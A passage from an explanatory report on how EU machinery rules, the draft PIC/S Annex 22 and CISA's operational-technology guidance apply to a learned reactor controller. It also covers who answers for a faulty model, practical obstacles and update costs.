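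An AI system that only optimises performance does not count as a safety component, but any AI system whose failure would endanger health and safety does. The reactor's learned controller could be classed either way, because its purpose is to shorten batches but its failure could cause a runaway without the trip. The company would probably argue that the trip makes the controller's failure harmless, and a proof that the trip works whatever the controller does would strengthen that argument. The company would also have to establish whether these rules cover its reactor, since a chemical vessel is less obviously machinery than a robot is.

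### Draft rules for drug manufacturing

*Annex 22*, from the international association of medicines inspectorates PIC/S, is a draft addition to Europe's rules on good manufacturing practice for medicines. It covers AI that directly affects patient safety, product quality or data integrity. Under the draft, a model in these critical uses should not keep learning and should always give the same output for the same input. This would rule out a controller that adapts during production, though a trained network that no longer changes could qualify. The draft also excludes generative AI and large language models from critical uses.

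Under the draft, a model must perform at least as well as the process it replaces, and companies must test it on data that its developers have not used. The draft does not mention formal proofs, so a company with a formal proof for its bioreactor controller would still have to run these tests.

Annex 22 was still a draft on 4 November 2026, according to Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) had received about 1,300 comments and expected to finish the text by the end of the year. GMP Publishing's *Annex 22* reports that EMA is reconsidering the ban on generative and adaptive AI in critical uses and planned a workshop for 30 June and 1 July to discuss guardrails and other controls. A proved safety filter might be one such guardrail, but under the present draft even a perfect filter would not make a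 language model acceptable in a critical use.

The draft allows less testing of a model when a person makes the final decision, but the company then has to monitor that person's performance. The Pharmaceutical Online article by the consultant Sachin Bhandari gives an example of why reviewing outputs one at a time may not be enough. A company used AI to rate the risk of manufacturing incidents. The model had learned from a sterile production site, and at a packaging site it rated every incident medium or low. Each rating looked plausible to the people who approved it, and the mistake became clear only when someone compared several months of ratings. An operator who approved a reactor controller's moves one at a time could similarly miss a slow build-up of reagent.

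### International guidance on AI in plants

Nine government agencies from seven countries published CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* in December 2025 as guidance for operators of critical infrastructure. CISA is the US cybersecurity agency, and operational technology means the computers that control physical equipment.

The agencies conclude that AI such as large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". They are more open to simpler models, such as small, pre-trained ones that run on PLCs to detect anomalies or maintain a known safe state. They also advise operators to limit AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop, and to make sure the plant can return to conventional automation or manual control.

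A learned reactor controller could follow this advice by recommending feed rates for an operator to approve. But if the operator has to approve every change, the company loses some of the benefit of automation. The guidance does not list formal proof as a substitute for the human, although a company could argue that a proved filter and backup address the same safety concern.

### Who answers for an incorrect model?

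Suppose a laboratory measures the heat of a reaction 10 per cent too low. A software vendor puts the figure into its model of the reactor, a verifier uses the model to prove the controller safe, and the company running the reactor approves the controller. If a batch then overheats out of control, the proof is still valid for the model, but the four organisations may blame one another for the model's error.

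CISA and its partners advise plant owners to agree on responsibilities in advance with the AI developer, the equipment supplier and any company that integrates the two. They also want vendors to tell customers about signs that an AI system may give improper advice or act inappropriately. The draft Annex 22 makes a process expert responsible for describing a model's purpose and expected inputs. It also requires the drug company to review the documentation for a model that a supplier trained.

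Following a standard does not transfer responsibility to the people who wrote it, since IEC disclaims liability for damage from the use of its publications. Contracts and national law determine who pays after an accident, and more than one company may have to, as with the five prosecuted over Buncefield. The plant's operator should probably record every assumption in the proof, who approved it, and what evidence they used. Koelemij similarly calls for clear ownership of decisions that AI supports.

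### Practical obstacles

Old equipment is one obstacle. CISA and its partners warn that many plants have controllers that lack standard data formats or enough computing power for AI, and that AI may respond too slowly for some control tasks. A company might therefore have to replace a working PLC before it could install a learned controller, and then approve the new PLC too.

Few plants have staff who can write formal specifications and interpret failed proofs. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues list missing tools, old systems, regulations and the need for training among the difficulties in automating their methods. A company can hire outside experts, as GSI did with CERN, but its own engineers still have to explain how the plant should behave.

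Updates create further work. Under the draft Annex 22, a company must assess every change to the model, the surrounding system or the process, and justify any decision not to retest. The European Union generally exempts high-risk AI systems already in use when its rules take effect, but a significant design change ends the exemption. People may need weeks to review a change even if rerunning the proof takes only seconds.

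A safety filter could reduce this work. If the filter, the plant and the limits stayed the same, the company could cite the existing proof when it retrained the controller. It would still have to check product quality, since a controller can stay within every temperature limit and still make a bad product.

The benefit also has to justify the expense. CISA and its partners advise companies to consider whether an established technology already meets their needs. Suppose a learned controller would earn the reactor's owner an extra £150,000 a year, and each update needs an approval that costs £50,000. With one update a year, the owner would keep two-thirds of the gain. With an update every three months, the approvals would cost £200,000 a year, and the owner would be better off keeping the old controller.
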